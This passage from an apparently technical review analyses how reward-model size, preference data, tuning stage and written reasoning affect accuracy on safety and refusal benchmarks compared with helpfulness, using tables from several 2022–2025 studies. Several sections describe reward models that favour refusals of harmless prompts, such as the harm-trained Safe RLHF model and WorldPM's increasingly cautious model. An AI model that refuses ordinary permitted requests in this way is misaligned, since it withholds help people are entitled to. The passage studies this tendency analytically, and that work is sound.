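Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models of that kind for RewardBench 2. They varied the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the number of passes over the data, from one to three. The data came from the Tülu collection, which has 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o chose the better answer, and from 80,000 pairs that the company Skywork selected from existing datasets. Because large models are expensive to train, the team searched for good settings mainly at 8 billion parameters and tried only the best combinations at 70 billion.

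Three of their comparisons change the reward model's size and keep the data the same. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, from 8 to 70 billion parameters. "Llama" stands for Llama 3.1 Instruct, and "Tülu" for a version of Tülu 3, which has the same base model but was tuned differently.

| Domain | Items | Llama, both collections | Tülu, both collections | Tülu, Tülu collection only |
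|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | +7.0 | +7.5 | +5.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | +8.2 | +9.9 | +3.3 |
| Ties | 102 | +11.9 | +22.5 | +17.0 |
| Safety | 450 | −1.2 | −2.9 | +2.0 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | −2.5 | −1.9 | −3.1 |
| Focus | 495 | −4.2 | −11.1 | −8.1 |

The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a model gets credit for scoring every right answer above the wrong ones. Precise instruction items include requests such as answering without the letter u. Focus items pair a normal answer with three that miss the point of the prompt.

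Between the small and large Llama models, safety fell from 89.6% to 88.4% and factuality rose from 74.3% to 81.3%. If the two models' errors are unrelated, which is a cautious assumption, the changes are −1.2 points (error 2.1) and +7.0 points (error 2.7). The gap between these changes is 8.2 points (error 3.4), which is unlikely to be due to chance. With the usual correlation of 0.5, the gap's error falls to 2.4 points, making chance even less likely.

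Safety's much higher starting score does not explain the difference from factuality, although it left less room to rise. A gain equal to factuality's in log-odds would have taken safety from 89.6% to 92.8%. The gap between the two changes is 0.53 in log-odds, with an error of 0.27 on the cautious assumption and 0.19 on the usual one. The models had not reached a ceiling either, since one of Skywork's own reward models, with 27 billion parameters, scored 96.9% on the same items.

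The results for the Tülu models are less consistent. The safety score fell by 2.9 points (1.5) on the combined data and rose by 2.0 (1.8) on the Tülu collection alone, from 81.1% to 83.1%. Neither change is clear by itself. Adding Skywork's pairs to the Tülu collection raised the 8-billion model's safety score by 8.7 points, far more than any change in size did.

Malik and colleagues published the best-scoring run for each combination of starting model and data. They tried more settings at 8 billion parameters than at 70 billion, which gave the smaller models more chances of a lucky high score. This could explain part of the fall in safety, but the same advantage should also have made factuality look worse at 70 billion, and factuality rose in all three comparisons.

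The safety items hardly test for over-refusal, so a larger reward model could also lose a point or two by favoring refusals less in general, and any improvement on harmless prompts would not raise its score.

Focus scores fall much more than safety scores, and the fall in focus is too large to be due to chance for all three pairs of models. Focus items test helpfulness and don't involve harm, so whatever limits safety scores at 70 billion parameters in these experiments also affects some helpfulness items.

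### Fifteen million votes from a forum

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined a wide range of model sizes with far more data. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The chosen answer in each pair was the one with more net votes from users, counting acceptance by the asker as an extra vote. Each model was trained on every pair once, with the same learning rate.

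Training on StackExchange votes from one subject carries over surprisingly well to others. In a preliminary test with 800,000 pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the mathematics site scored about as well on general benchmarks as one trained on the whole network. However, the voters were not judging whether an assistant should refuse, so whatever the models learned about refusals came indirectly.

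Wang and colleagues tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on a range of tests during training. The loss fell steadily at every model size on pairs where one answer contained a planted error or missed the point of the question. On six tests of code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve, the 7-billion model improved on some and got worse on others, and the 72-billion model improved on all six. On pairs that people or GPT-4 had labelled by general preference, more training brought no lasting improvement at any size.

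The safety results differ in pattern from those for code and knowledge. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the smallest model's loss kept falling, while the two larger models' losses fell and then levelled off, with accuracy above 90%. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, the loss fell at 1.5 billion parameters, levelled off at 7 billion and rose at 72 billion, so more forum data made the largest model worse at predicting those labels.

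Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to harmless prompts that look harmful. They report that on RM-Bench the loss for truly harmful prompts fell and levelled off, while the loss for harmless ones rose late in training. They conclude that the reward model had become too cautious.

The published accuracies show that Safety-Response must be the harmless part of RM-Bench's safety subset, although the passage links that name to the harmful prompts. One model scores 87.90% on Safety-Response, which is 138 of the 157 harmless prompts but doesn't match any whole number of the 284 harmful ones. It scores 98.59% on Safety-Refuse, or 280 of the 284 harmful prompts. Elsewhere in the appendix, Wang and colleagues write that accuracy on Safety-Refuse stayed very high while accuracy on the other safety tests declined. That fits their account of growing caution, so they probably got only the name wrong,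 not the curves.

Growing caution still cannot explain the result on RMB, because its harmlessness half contains no harmless prompts, contrary to what Wang and colleagues assume. A more plausible explanation is that GPT-4 labelled the pairs, often choosing between two acceptable answers. Forum voters may have different tastes from GPT-4, and a model that learns the voters' tastes more thoroughly will then agree less with GPT-4. The loss on RMB's helpfulness pairs, which GPT-4 also labelled, did not improve either.

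### The same data at 7 and 72 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues also tuned 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and a collection from the RLHFlow project (about 800,000). They ran each experiment twice, once from the plain language model and once from the model they had trained on forum votes. The first runs isolate the effect of size. The table gives the change in accuracy from 7 to 72 billion parameters, in percentage points.

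| Test | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | +6.8 | +6.6 | +11.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | +5.3 | +8.8 | +10.5 |
| Hard chat pairs (RewardBench) | +6.9 | +14.2 | +8.1 |
| Helpfulness (RMB) | +3.9 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | +0.6 | −0.6 | −3.1 |
| All safety pairs (RewardBench) | +7.3 | +0.1 | −1.8 |
| Should-respond pairs (RM-Bench) | +6.7 | +1.9 | +3.8 |
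| Should-refuse pairs (RM-Bench) | −0.7 | +0.5 | −7.0 |

The larger model did better on knowledge, code and hard chat pairs with every training dataset. On safety, the result depended on both the training dataset and the test. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the larger model scored 7.3 points higher than the smaller one when trained on HelpSteer2, but 1.8 points lower when trained on RLHFlow.

Part of the gain with HelpSteer2 comes from the models relying less on answer length. Wang and colleagues found that reward models depend heavily on length at first, and less as model size and training data increase. Early in training on the forum data, a model got 82% of pairs right when the better answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. Refusals tend to be short, so a weaker preference for long answers raises accuracy on should-refuse pairs even if the model learns nothing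 about harm.

To allow for this, Wang and colleagues published a second set of scores corrected for style. They add terms for length and formatting to the difference between the two rewards, and choose the weights that best fit the labels. With this correction, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench's safety pairs rises from 82.8% to 90.7%, and the gain from size shrinks from 7.3 points to 1.3. On RMB harmlessness, the small rise with size becomes a fall, from 72.7% to 69.4%.

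The correction probably overstates agreement on safety pairs. If most of the correct answers in a set are short refusals, weights fitted to the labels can identify them by their length, and the corrected figure then includes correct choices that come from the weights rather than the reward model. The uncorrected figures are a better guide to how a reward model would behave in training, where nobody adjusts its scores.

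RM-Bench's two safety parts make it possible to separate discrimination from lean, using the formulas from signal detection theory.

| Data | Parameters | Should-respond accuracy | Should-refuse accuracy | Discrimination | Lean towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7 billion | 87.9% | 98.6% | 3.37 | +0.51 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72 billion | 94.6% | 97.9% | 3.64 | +0.21 |
| UltraFeedback | 7 billion | 95.5% | 96.5% | 3.51 | +0.05 |
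| UltraFeedback | 72 billion | 97.5% | 97.0% | 3.83 | −0.03 |
| RLHFlow | 7 billion | 91.1% | 95.8% | 3.07 | +0.19 |
| RLHFlow | 72 billion | 94.9% | 88.7% | 2.85 | −0.21 |

When two model sizes are compared, the error is about 0.2 for a change in discrimination and about 0.1 for a change in lean. Discrimination rose slightly on two datasets and fell slightly on the third, but none of these changes is clear. The lean moved towards compliance on all three datasets, and the shift was clear for HelpSteer2 and RLHFlow. With RLHFlow, the larger model got 20 more of the 284 harmful prompts wrong and 6 more of the 157 harmless ones right.

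In these runs, the larger models were less likely to refuse, whereas Wang and colleagues describe the forum-trained model as more cautious as its size increases. These findings are compatible because the training data differ, but they show that greater size has no fixed effect on how cautious a reward model is.

### From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on curated data

Below 8 billion parameters, safety improves much more regularly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained seven reward models of different sizes, four based on Alibaba's Qwen3 and three on Meta's Llama, on the same 26 million preference pairs. They started from 40 million pairs in public datasets. People checked a small part with the help of search engines and language models, and AI judges then used these examples to guide how they labelled or filtered the rest. The table shows the models' accuracy on four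 domains of RewardBench 2 and on RMB, where a model has to rank the best answer above several others.

| Model | Factuality | Mathematics | Focus | Safety | RMB helpfulness | RMB harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.2% | 71.6% | 79.4% | 84.4% | 68.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8% | 72.7% | 88.5% | 89.1% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.3% | 73.2% | 96.6% | 92.2% | 74.7% | 75.1% |
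| Qwen3 8B | 79.8% | 77.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.9% | 59.6% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2% | 69.4% | 96.0% | 93.1% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 77.6% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 82.3% | 82.8% |

Safety scores rise with each increase in model size in both families. Whether they rise as fast as factuality scores depends on whether the gains are measured in percentage points or log-odds. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, factuality gains 21.6 points and safety only 9.6, but the log-odds gains are nearly equal, at 1.04 for factuality and 1.06 for safety. For Llama, the log-odds gains are 1.26 for factuality and 1.45 for safety.

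On the log-odds scale, agreement on mathematics rises more slowly with model size than agreement on safety in both families. Among the Qwen3 models, it rises by 0.28, about a quarter of the gain on safety. If mathematics were the standard for helpfulness, safety would seem to respond unusually well to size.

The two RMB columns allow a fairer comparison, because GPT-4 labelled both halves and the Qwen3 models start from almost the same accuracy on each. Their accuracy rises 8.1 points on helpfulness and 6.7 on harmlessness, or 0.41 and 0.34 in log-odds. The gap is wider for the Llama models, which gain 14.3 points on helpfulness and 9.6 on harmlessness. Accuracy on harmlessness may grow a little more slowly, but the difference is much smaller than the one between factuality and safety at 70 billion parameters.

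The Llama models differ in version as well as size, since the 1B and 3B models are Llama 3.2 and the 8B model is Llama 3.1. The 8B Llama model also scores well above the Qwen3 model of the same size on several tests, so the jump from 3B to 8B may not be due to size alone. The Qwen3 results are therefore a safer guide to the effect of size. Their gains shrink at the largest sizes, with safety rising 1.8 points (1.2) and factuality 2.5 (1.9) from 4B to 8B.

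Liu and colleagues trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters because of the cost. The obvious missing experiment is to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 26 million pairs. It would show whether agreement on safety pairs levels off at that size or whether Malik and colleagues' large models lacked enough good safety data.

### Safety against helpfulness, or convention against knowledge

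Dividing the pairs into safety and helpfulness does not explain these results well. At 70 billion parameters, agreement improves greatly on some kinds of helpfulness pair but stalls or declines on others. With two of Wang and colleagues' three datasets, agreement on RMB's helpfulness pairs barely changes with model size, much as it does on RMB's harmlessness pairs.

Another possibility is that size helps more when the better answer depends on knowledge than when it depends on convention. A reward model needs facts and skills to spot a false date or a faulty program, and larger language models pick these up before any preference training. But a reward model can learn only from labels whether the labellers prefer a brief refusal or a longer, kinder one. A small model can usually recognise a request for help with a burglary, so further general knowledge may add little, and the preference data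 may matter more.

Wang and colleagues' runs that start from the forum-trained model support this idea. At 72 billion parameters, starting from that model raised style-corrected accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons on tests with objectively right answers (eight tests across three datasets). In the 12 comparisons on the four safety tests, accuracy rose in 5, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 1. The model evidently learned a good deal about correctness from forum votes that carried over to new data, but little about how an assistant should handle harmful requests. When the researchers varied the amount of forum training before tuning, the tests of correctness again improved most consistently.

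Convention doesn't easily explain the results on precise instructions and focus. A computer program can check whether an answer avoids the letter u, so convention plays no part, yet accuracy on precise instructions fell slightly at 70 billion parameters in all three of Malik and colleagues' comparisons. Those falls could be due to chance, since there were only 160 items, but chance can't explain the falls in focus. Convention is an unlikely explanation there too, because almost anyone would judge an answer worse if it missed the point of the prompt.

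Malik and colleagues modelled the focus domain on the hard chat pairs in RewardBench, many of which also pair a good answer with one that responds to a slightly different prompt. With Wang and colleagues' data, accuracy on the hard chat pairs rose by 7 to 14 points from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but with Malik and colleagues' data, accuracy on focus fell by 4 to 11 points. Differences in training data or settings can therefore reverse the effect of size on a single skill. Changes of a point or two in safety are much smaller than these shifts, and the standard errors do not account for differences in training data or settings.

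Safety pairs also require some knowledge, since a reward model can't reliably classify a question about killing a process as harmless unless it has learned what that command does on a computer. Larger models should therefore do better on should-respond pairs, and accuracy on these pairs did rise with size on all three of Wang and colleagues' datasets. With RLHFlow, however, discrimination did not improve, and the larger model gained on harmless prompts only by scoring compliance above refusal more often on harmful prompts too. With HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, discrimination rose by about 0.3, which is consistent with better knowledge, but 157 harmless prompts are too few to distinguish that rise from chance.

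## Experiments that change the training data, the tuning stage or the reasoning

In the RewardBench 2 experiments, increasing a reward model from 8 to 70 billion parameters changed its safety score by at most three points. Changing the preference pairs while keeping the model size fixed changed the score by five to nine points. The effect of the starting model's tuning stage is less certain, and training AI judges to reason before giving a verdict has helped more with mathematics than with safety. Standard errors are again in brackets.

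### Two collections of preference pairs

Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the Tülu collection, the Skywork collection or both. Three are Tülu 3 models taken after successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL). The other two are the finished chat models Llama 3.1 Instruct and Qwen 2.5 Instruct.

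| Starting model | Safety, Tülu pairs | Safety, Skywork pairs | Safety, both | Factuality, Tülu pairs | Factuality, Skywork pairs | Factuality, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.8% | 74.3% | 62.9% | 73.3% |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 81.3% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 72.6% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| Tülu 3 RL | 81.8% | 89.3% | 86.4% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.7% | 92.0% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
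| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 78.4% | 83.6% | 79.8% | 69.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% |

With all five starting models, training on Skywork's 80,000 pairs gave higher safety scores and lower factuality scores than training on Tülu's 270,000. For Tülu 3 SFT, the differences are +6.9 points (1.7) on safety and −11.4 (2.1) on factuality. Because these differences have opposite signs, the contrast does not depend on the scale used for either score.

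The kind of preference pair evidently matters more than the number. Adding the Tülu collection to Skywork's more than quadruples the number of pairs. This raises factuality by 10 to 16 points with every starting model, but safety falls by 2 to 4 points with four of them and rises by 1.8 with Tülu 3 SFT. Adding Skywork's pairs to the Tülu collection increases the total by only 30%, yet raises safety by 4.5 points on average and factuality by 2.0. Plotting accuracy against the number of pairs would hide this difference and would suggest that factuality grows with data and safety does not. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the effect of size on safety depended on the preference dataset.

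An overall average can rise while the safety score falls. When Malik and colleagues added the Tülu pairs to the Skywork pairs in Qwen's training data, its average over the six domains rose from 64.5% to 73.3%, but its safety score fell by 3.8 points (1.8). More than half of the rise in the average came from the 102 items with several right answers, where the score rose from 56.0% to 87.6%. A developer who chose the training data by the average would have accepted the lower safety score, perhaps without noticing.

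Skywork chose its pairs to produce reward models that score highly on existing benchmarks, which may explain part of its advantage. Malik and colleagues designed the safety, focus and mathematics items of RewardBench 2 as improved versions of parts of the first RewardBench. Reward models trained on Skywork's pairs score 7 to 22 points higher on focus than those trained on Tülu's, and 5 to 9 points higher on safety, but they have no consistent advantage on mathematics. A reward model may learn more about refusals from Skywork's pairs, or the pairs may just resemble the test items. Pairs that only made a reward model favour refusals more would also raise the safety score.

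### More passes over the same pairs

Another way to tune a reward model more is to train it for longer on the same pairs. Malik and colleagues compared one, two and three passes over the data at several learning rates. The headings in their table of these runs do not match those of the main results, but the columns can be identified from runs that appear in both tables. Each cell lists the scores after one, two and three passes, in that order.

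| Starting model and pairs | Learning rate | Safety | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu pairs | 0.000001 | 76.7, 80.2, 82.2 | 68.0, 70.9, 70.3 | 54.7, 58.6, 67.3 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu pairs | 0.000003 | 78.7, 81.1, 80.2 | 70.3, 74.3, 67.8 | 59.8, 71.3, 69.7 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Tülu pairs | 0.00002 | 75.3, 68.4, 64.9 | 65.7, 61.7, 57.3 | 57.4, 56.6, 62.2 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, Skywork pairs | 0.000003 | 91.1, 88.0, 90.9 | 62.9, 62.9, 65.9 | 82.6, 93.7, 88.7 |
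| Qwen 2.5 Instruct, Tülu pairs | 0.000003 | 88.0, 78.4, 79.8 | 73.3, 69.1, 66.7 | 63.2, 76.0, 74.5 |

At the lowest learning rate, two extra passes raised safety by 5.5 points (1.9) and factuality by 2.3 (2.1). At the highest, they caused overtraining and lowered safety by 10.4 points and factuality by 8.4. In the oddest result, Qwen's second pass over the Tülu pairs lowered its safety score by 9.6 points (1.8) and its factuality score by 4.2, but raised its focus score by 12.8.

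Qwen's result also weakens the comparison between the two collections, because the main results include only the run with the best average for each combination of starting model and data. Qwen's two-pass run on the Tülu pairs averaged 63.7%, and its one-pass run averaged 63.4%. If the one-pass run had averaged higher, Qwen's published safety score with the Tülu pairs would have been 88.0%, above the 83.6% with Skywork's. For Tülu 3 SFT, the choice of run doesn't change which collection scores higher on safety, because the worst of the three Skywork runs scored 88.0% and the best of the nine Tülu runs scored 82.2%.

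Runs with identical settings differ too. Malik and colleagues list two cases in which a pair of runs had the same starting model, preference pairs, learning rate and number of passes, and in each case the runs' six-domain averages differ by about one point. Averaging smooths out much of the variation, so if the domains vary independently, scores in a single domain would differ by about $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ times as much. This is a rough guess from only two cases, but it means that a change of two or three points in safety between single runs may come from training noise.

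### Filtering the refusals and changing the labels

A comparison of Zephyr alpha and Zephyr beta, two models from the company Hugging Face, comes closer to isolating one feature of the data. Both have 7 billion parameters and were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. According to Lambert and colleagues, they differ only in how their developers filtered that dataset. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

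| Pairs | Zephyr alpha | Zephyr beta |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| Offensive prompts | 58.0% | 32.0% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 71.3% | 62.5% |
| XSTest, should-refuse | 79.2% | 61.7% |
| XSTest, should-respond | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| All safety pairs | 74.3% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics and code | 75.1% | 77.9% |

Beta scores 13.3 points (1.7) lower than alpha on safety and 2.8 (1.2) higher on mathematics and code. The whole loss comes from should-refuse pairs. On the XSTest pairs, the lean moves from −0.52 to −0.84, a clear shift of 0.32 (0.10) towards compliance. Discrimination falls by 0.39 (0.20), from 2.67 to 2.28, but this change is only about twice its error. The filtering made the model less inclined to prefer refusals and may also have made it somewhat worse at telling the prompts apart.

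Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals from the dataset, though their wording doesn't make clear which version lacks them. The scores make most sense if it was beta and the missing refusals were mostly the chosen answers. Removing pairs in which a refusal was the rejected answer would have had the opposite effect.

The question labellers answer can matter even more than the filtering. The PKU-Alignment group at Peking University trained two 7-billion-parameter models for its Safe RLHF project, one on judgements of helpfulness and the other on judgements of harm. Lambert and colleagues scored both on XSTest. The helpfulness model got 15.6% of the should-refuse pairs and 78.8% of the should-respond pairs right, which gives a discrimination of −0.21 (0.15) and a lean of −0.91. It preferred compliance about as often for harmful prompts as for harmless ones. The harm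 model got 99.4% of the should-refuse pairs and 35.2% of the should-respond pairs right, which gives a discrimination of about 2.1 and a lean of about +1.4.

Training on labels about harm therefore produced a model that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but still prefers the refusal on almost two thirds of the harmless ones. Its accuracy on easy chat pairs was 61.7%, compared with 81.8% for the helpfulness model. In the experiments so far, no increase in model size has changed agreement on refusals nearly as much as these labels did.

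### Starting from a later stage of tuning

The preference data alone do not determine the result. Tülu 2 with 7 billion parameters and Zephyr beta both went through DPO on UltraFeedback, but they had different base models (Llama 2 and Mistral, respectively) and were trained on different example answers in the stage before. Lambert and colleagues found that Tülu 2 scored 12.3 points higher than Zephyr beta on safety and 6.1 points lower on mathematics and code.

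Malik and colleagues varied the starting model more systematically. They trained reward models on the combined Tülu and Skywork pairs, starting from two raw language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and from chat models that developers had built on them.

| Starting model | Safety | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, raw | 82.7% | 72.0% | 83.2% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 89.8% | 73.3% | 88.9% |
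| Tülu 3 DPO | 86.0% | 75.2% | 85.5% |
| Tülu 3 RL | 86.4% | 76.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 89.6% | 74.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, raw | 83.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 79.8% | 74.7% | 81.4% |

The first five models are all built on the raw Llama 3.1. Starting from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of the raw model raised safety by 6.9 points (1.6) and factuality by 2.3 (2.0). In log-odds, the gains are 0.59 and 0.12, so the higher starting score on safety does not explain the difference. Tülu 3 SFT, which a different team tuned from the same raw model, gave almost the same gain on safety. With Qwen, however, safety fell by 3.3 points (1.8) and factuality rose by 4.8 (2.1).

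Tuning Tülu 3 further after the SFT stage appears to improve factuality but reduce safety. From SFT to RL, factuality rose by 3.1 points (2.0) and safety fell by 3.4 (1.5). The whole fall in safety came at the DPO stage. Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities from chat tuning carry over to the reward model. They write that most domains improve while safety drops, in line with the chat models' own abilities.

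Their other results do not support this account of the later stages. Focus also fell, by 4.1 points (1.5) from SFT to RL, so the decline was not limited to safety. More importantly, safety fell only with the combined pairs. Safety scores for the three stages were 81.1%, 81.3% and 81.8% with the Tülu pairs alone, and 88.0%, 90.4% and 89.3% with Skywork's alone. If a weaker tendency to refuse had carried over from the DPO and RL stages, it should have lowered the safety scores whichever pairs were used next. Averaged over the three sets of pairs, safety is 86.3%, 85.9% and 85.8%, and factuality is 70.2%, 70.3% and 69.7%. Training noise could explain the changes in both.

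Carry-over is more plausible for the step from raw language model to chat model, at least in the Llama family. A chat model has already learned to refuse some requests, so training on preference pairs may only need to attach a score to a distinction the model already makes. A raw model has to learn much more of that distinction from the pairs. It is unclear why this explanation should fail with Qwen. Alibaba may have given Qwen less safety training, or the lower score may come from the choice of run, since an extra pass over the Tülu pairs alone had lowered Qwen's score by nearly ten points.

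A reward model's preference for familiar writing might also produce such effects. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank the answers of eight chat models to 977 general prompts. Each reward model tended to rank answers from its own starting model, or from that model's relatives, higher than other reward models did, whichever collection it was trained on. Several Llama and Qwen models wrote answers for the safety items in RewardBench 2. One was a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters, and a model that weak is likely to comply with a harmful request. A reward model built on Qwen could lose points by favouring those answers for their style, but the researchers did not test for this on safety items.

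To separate these explanations, researchers could tune the same raw model into two chat models, using the same example answers except that only one set includes refusals. Training a reward model from each chat model on identical pairs would show how much of the safety score comes from the earlier tuning.

### Written reasoning in Constitutional AI

An AI judge can also spend more computation on each verdict. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Constitutional AI* (2022), giving language models of up to 52 billion parameters 438 comparisons as multiple-choice questions. About half were older comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness by Askell and colleagues, on which models already scored above 90%. Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder ones, mostly subtle tests of harmlessness. In some of these, an evasive answer is worse than a harmless answer that engages with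 the user, so a judge that always favoured refusals would get them wrong.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before choosing raised accuracy considerably in the larger models. Averaging the verdicts from five separate rounds of reasoning raised it a little further. Bai and colleagues concluded from the trend that judges larger than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. But they plotted one score for all 438 comparisons, so the result does not show whether reasoning helped more with harmlessness than with helpfulness.

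The method also replaced human labels on harm with written rules. For each of 182,831 harmful prompts, a chat model wrote two answers. A judge compared them using one of 16 principles, drawn at random, such as one that begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The judge's probabilities for the two answers became the label. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

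Reasoning caused a problem at this step. Once a judge has argued for an answer, it gives that answer a probability close to 1, even when the case is doubtful. If $t$ is the judge's probability that the first answer is better, and $\Delta$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's, the loss for that pair is

$$-t\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This loss is lowest when $\Delta = \log[t/(1-t)]$. A label of 0.99 therefore pushes the two rewards 4.6 points apart, while a label of 0.6 pushes them 0.4 apart. Bai and colleagues raised every label below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowered every label above 0.6 to 0.6. Without this limit, the chat model learned to give more extreme responses.

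The limit does not change which answer is preferred in each pair, so it does not affect the judge's preference agreement. Two sets of labels with equal accuracy can produce chat models that behave differently. Crowdworkers found the chat model trained on labels produced with reasoning slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on labels produced without it. Rewording the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to improve the model's responses, although the researchers did not measure this as accuracy on refusals.

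### Reward models trained to reason

By 2025, developers were training judges specifically to reason about preference pairs. In *ReasonGRM*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) started from QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained to reason at length, and took their pairs from Skywork's collection of 80,000. In the first of three training stages, the model judged each pair several times, and reinforcement learning rewarded the correct verdicts. They skipped pairs that the model always got right or always got wrong, because these offer little to learn from.

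Next, this trained judge writes several pieces of reasoning for each pair, and the researchers keep those that end in the correct verdict. They score each piece of reasoning $R$ and its verdict $a$ by

$$R^* = \left(\frac{1}{L_R}\sum_{i=1}^{L_R} p_i\right)\left(\frac{1}{L_a}\sum_{j=1}^{L_a} q_j\right)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the probabilities that the judge gave to each token of the reasoning and of the verdict, and $L_R$ and $L_a$ are their lengths in tokens. A high score means that the judge gave consistently high probabilities to these tokens. The original QwQ then learns to imitate the best-scoring reasoning for each pair. In the last stage, reinforcement learning continues on the pairs that the model still sometimes gets wrong.

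Chen and colleagues also trained three ordinary chat models to imitate the selected reasoning, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the gains over each starting model on RewardBench, in percentage points and then in log-odds. The row for QwQ covers all three stages.

| Starting model | Hard chat pairs | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.0 / 0.97 | +8.0 / 0.57 | +11.5 / 0.53 |
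| Qwen 2.5 7B | +16.4 / 0.77 | +3.6 / 0.26 | +3.7 / 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +14.4 / 0.77 | +3.0 / 0.26 | +12.1 / 1.22 |
| QwQ 32B | +3.1 / 0.21 | +2.3 / 0.25 | +1.3 / 0.70 |

Measured in log-odds, safety scores rose about as much as mathematics and code scores in the two smallest models, but much less in the two larger ones. QwQ started at 97.5% on mathematics and code, so its gain of 1.3 points there removed half of its errors, while training removed a fifth of its errors on safety. Its safety score was highest after the second stage, at 91.8%, and fell to 90.8% after the last, though that drop could be due to chance.

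None of these gains can be attributed to reasoning alone, because the models also learned from Skywork's labels, which had raised safety scores without any reasoning in Malik and colleagues' experiments. QwQ also already reasoned before the training began. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning better by comparing selected reasoning with random reasoning. Both sets ended in correct verdicts and differed only in how the researchers chose them. Selected reasoning improved accuracy on mathematics and code by 1.5, 0.5 and 1.7 points in the three chat models, while the differences on safety were −0.5, +0.6 and −0.1. These effects are small, with errors of about a point each, but they provide no evidence that more confident reasoning makes a judge better at refusal pairs.

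Reward models that reason do not always beat those that only output a score. Skywork's own reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on Skywork's collection of pairs, outputs a score without reasoning. On RewardBench, it scored 90.6% on safety and 96.2% on mathematics and code, compared with 86.9% and 74.0% for Chen and colleagues' reasoning version of Llama. The comparison puts the reasoning model at a disadvantage because it learned only by imitation, but a small model gains little from reasoning that it cannot carry out well.

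Results for reasoning at larger sizes are more favourable on RM-Bench, which controls for length and formatting. Chen and colleagues compared their model with RM-R1, another family of reasoning judges from 2025, and with reward models that only output a score.

| Model | Parameters | Reasons first | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | No | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% |
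| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 | 70 billion | No | 66.3% | 65.6% | 56.8% | 94.8% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | No | 71.2% | 59.8% | 59.4% | 87.5% |
| RM-R1, from Qwen Instruct | 32 billion | Yes | 75.3% | 80.2% | 66.8% | 93.9% |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 32 billion | Yes | 74.2% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 95.4% |
| ReasonGRM | 32 billion | Yes | 82.1% | 94.7% | 80.3% | 90.0% |

The reasoning models lead by 15 to 35 points on mathematics and by 7 to 26 on code. On safety, none of them beats the 8-billion-parameter model that only outputs a score. Safety scores were already high but could still have improved, and ReasonGRM makes more than twice as many errors on safety as Skywork's model.

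The two versions of RM-R1 come closest to a controlled comparison. Both have 32 billion parameters and are built on Qwen, but one starts from an ordinary chat model and the other from a version that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's written reasoning. Starting from the reasoning version raised accuracy by 11.6 points on mathematics and 7.3 on code, but only 1.5 on safety. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, it lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 77.1%, a drop that is clear even if each prompt counts only once. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, accuracy changed by less than a point.

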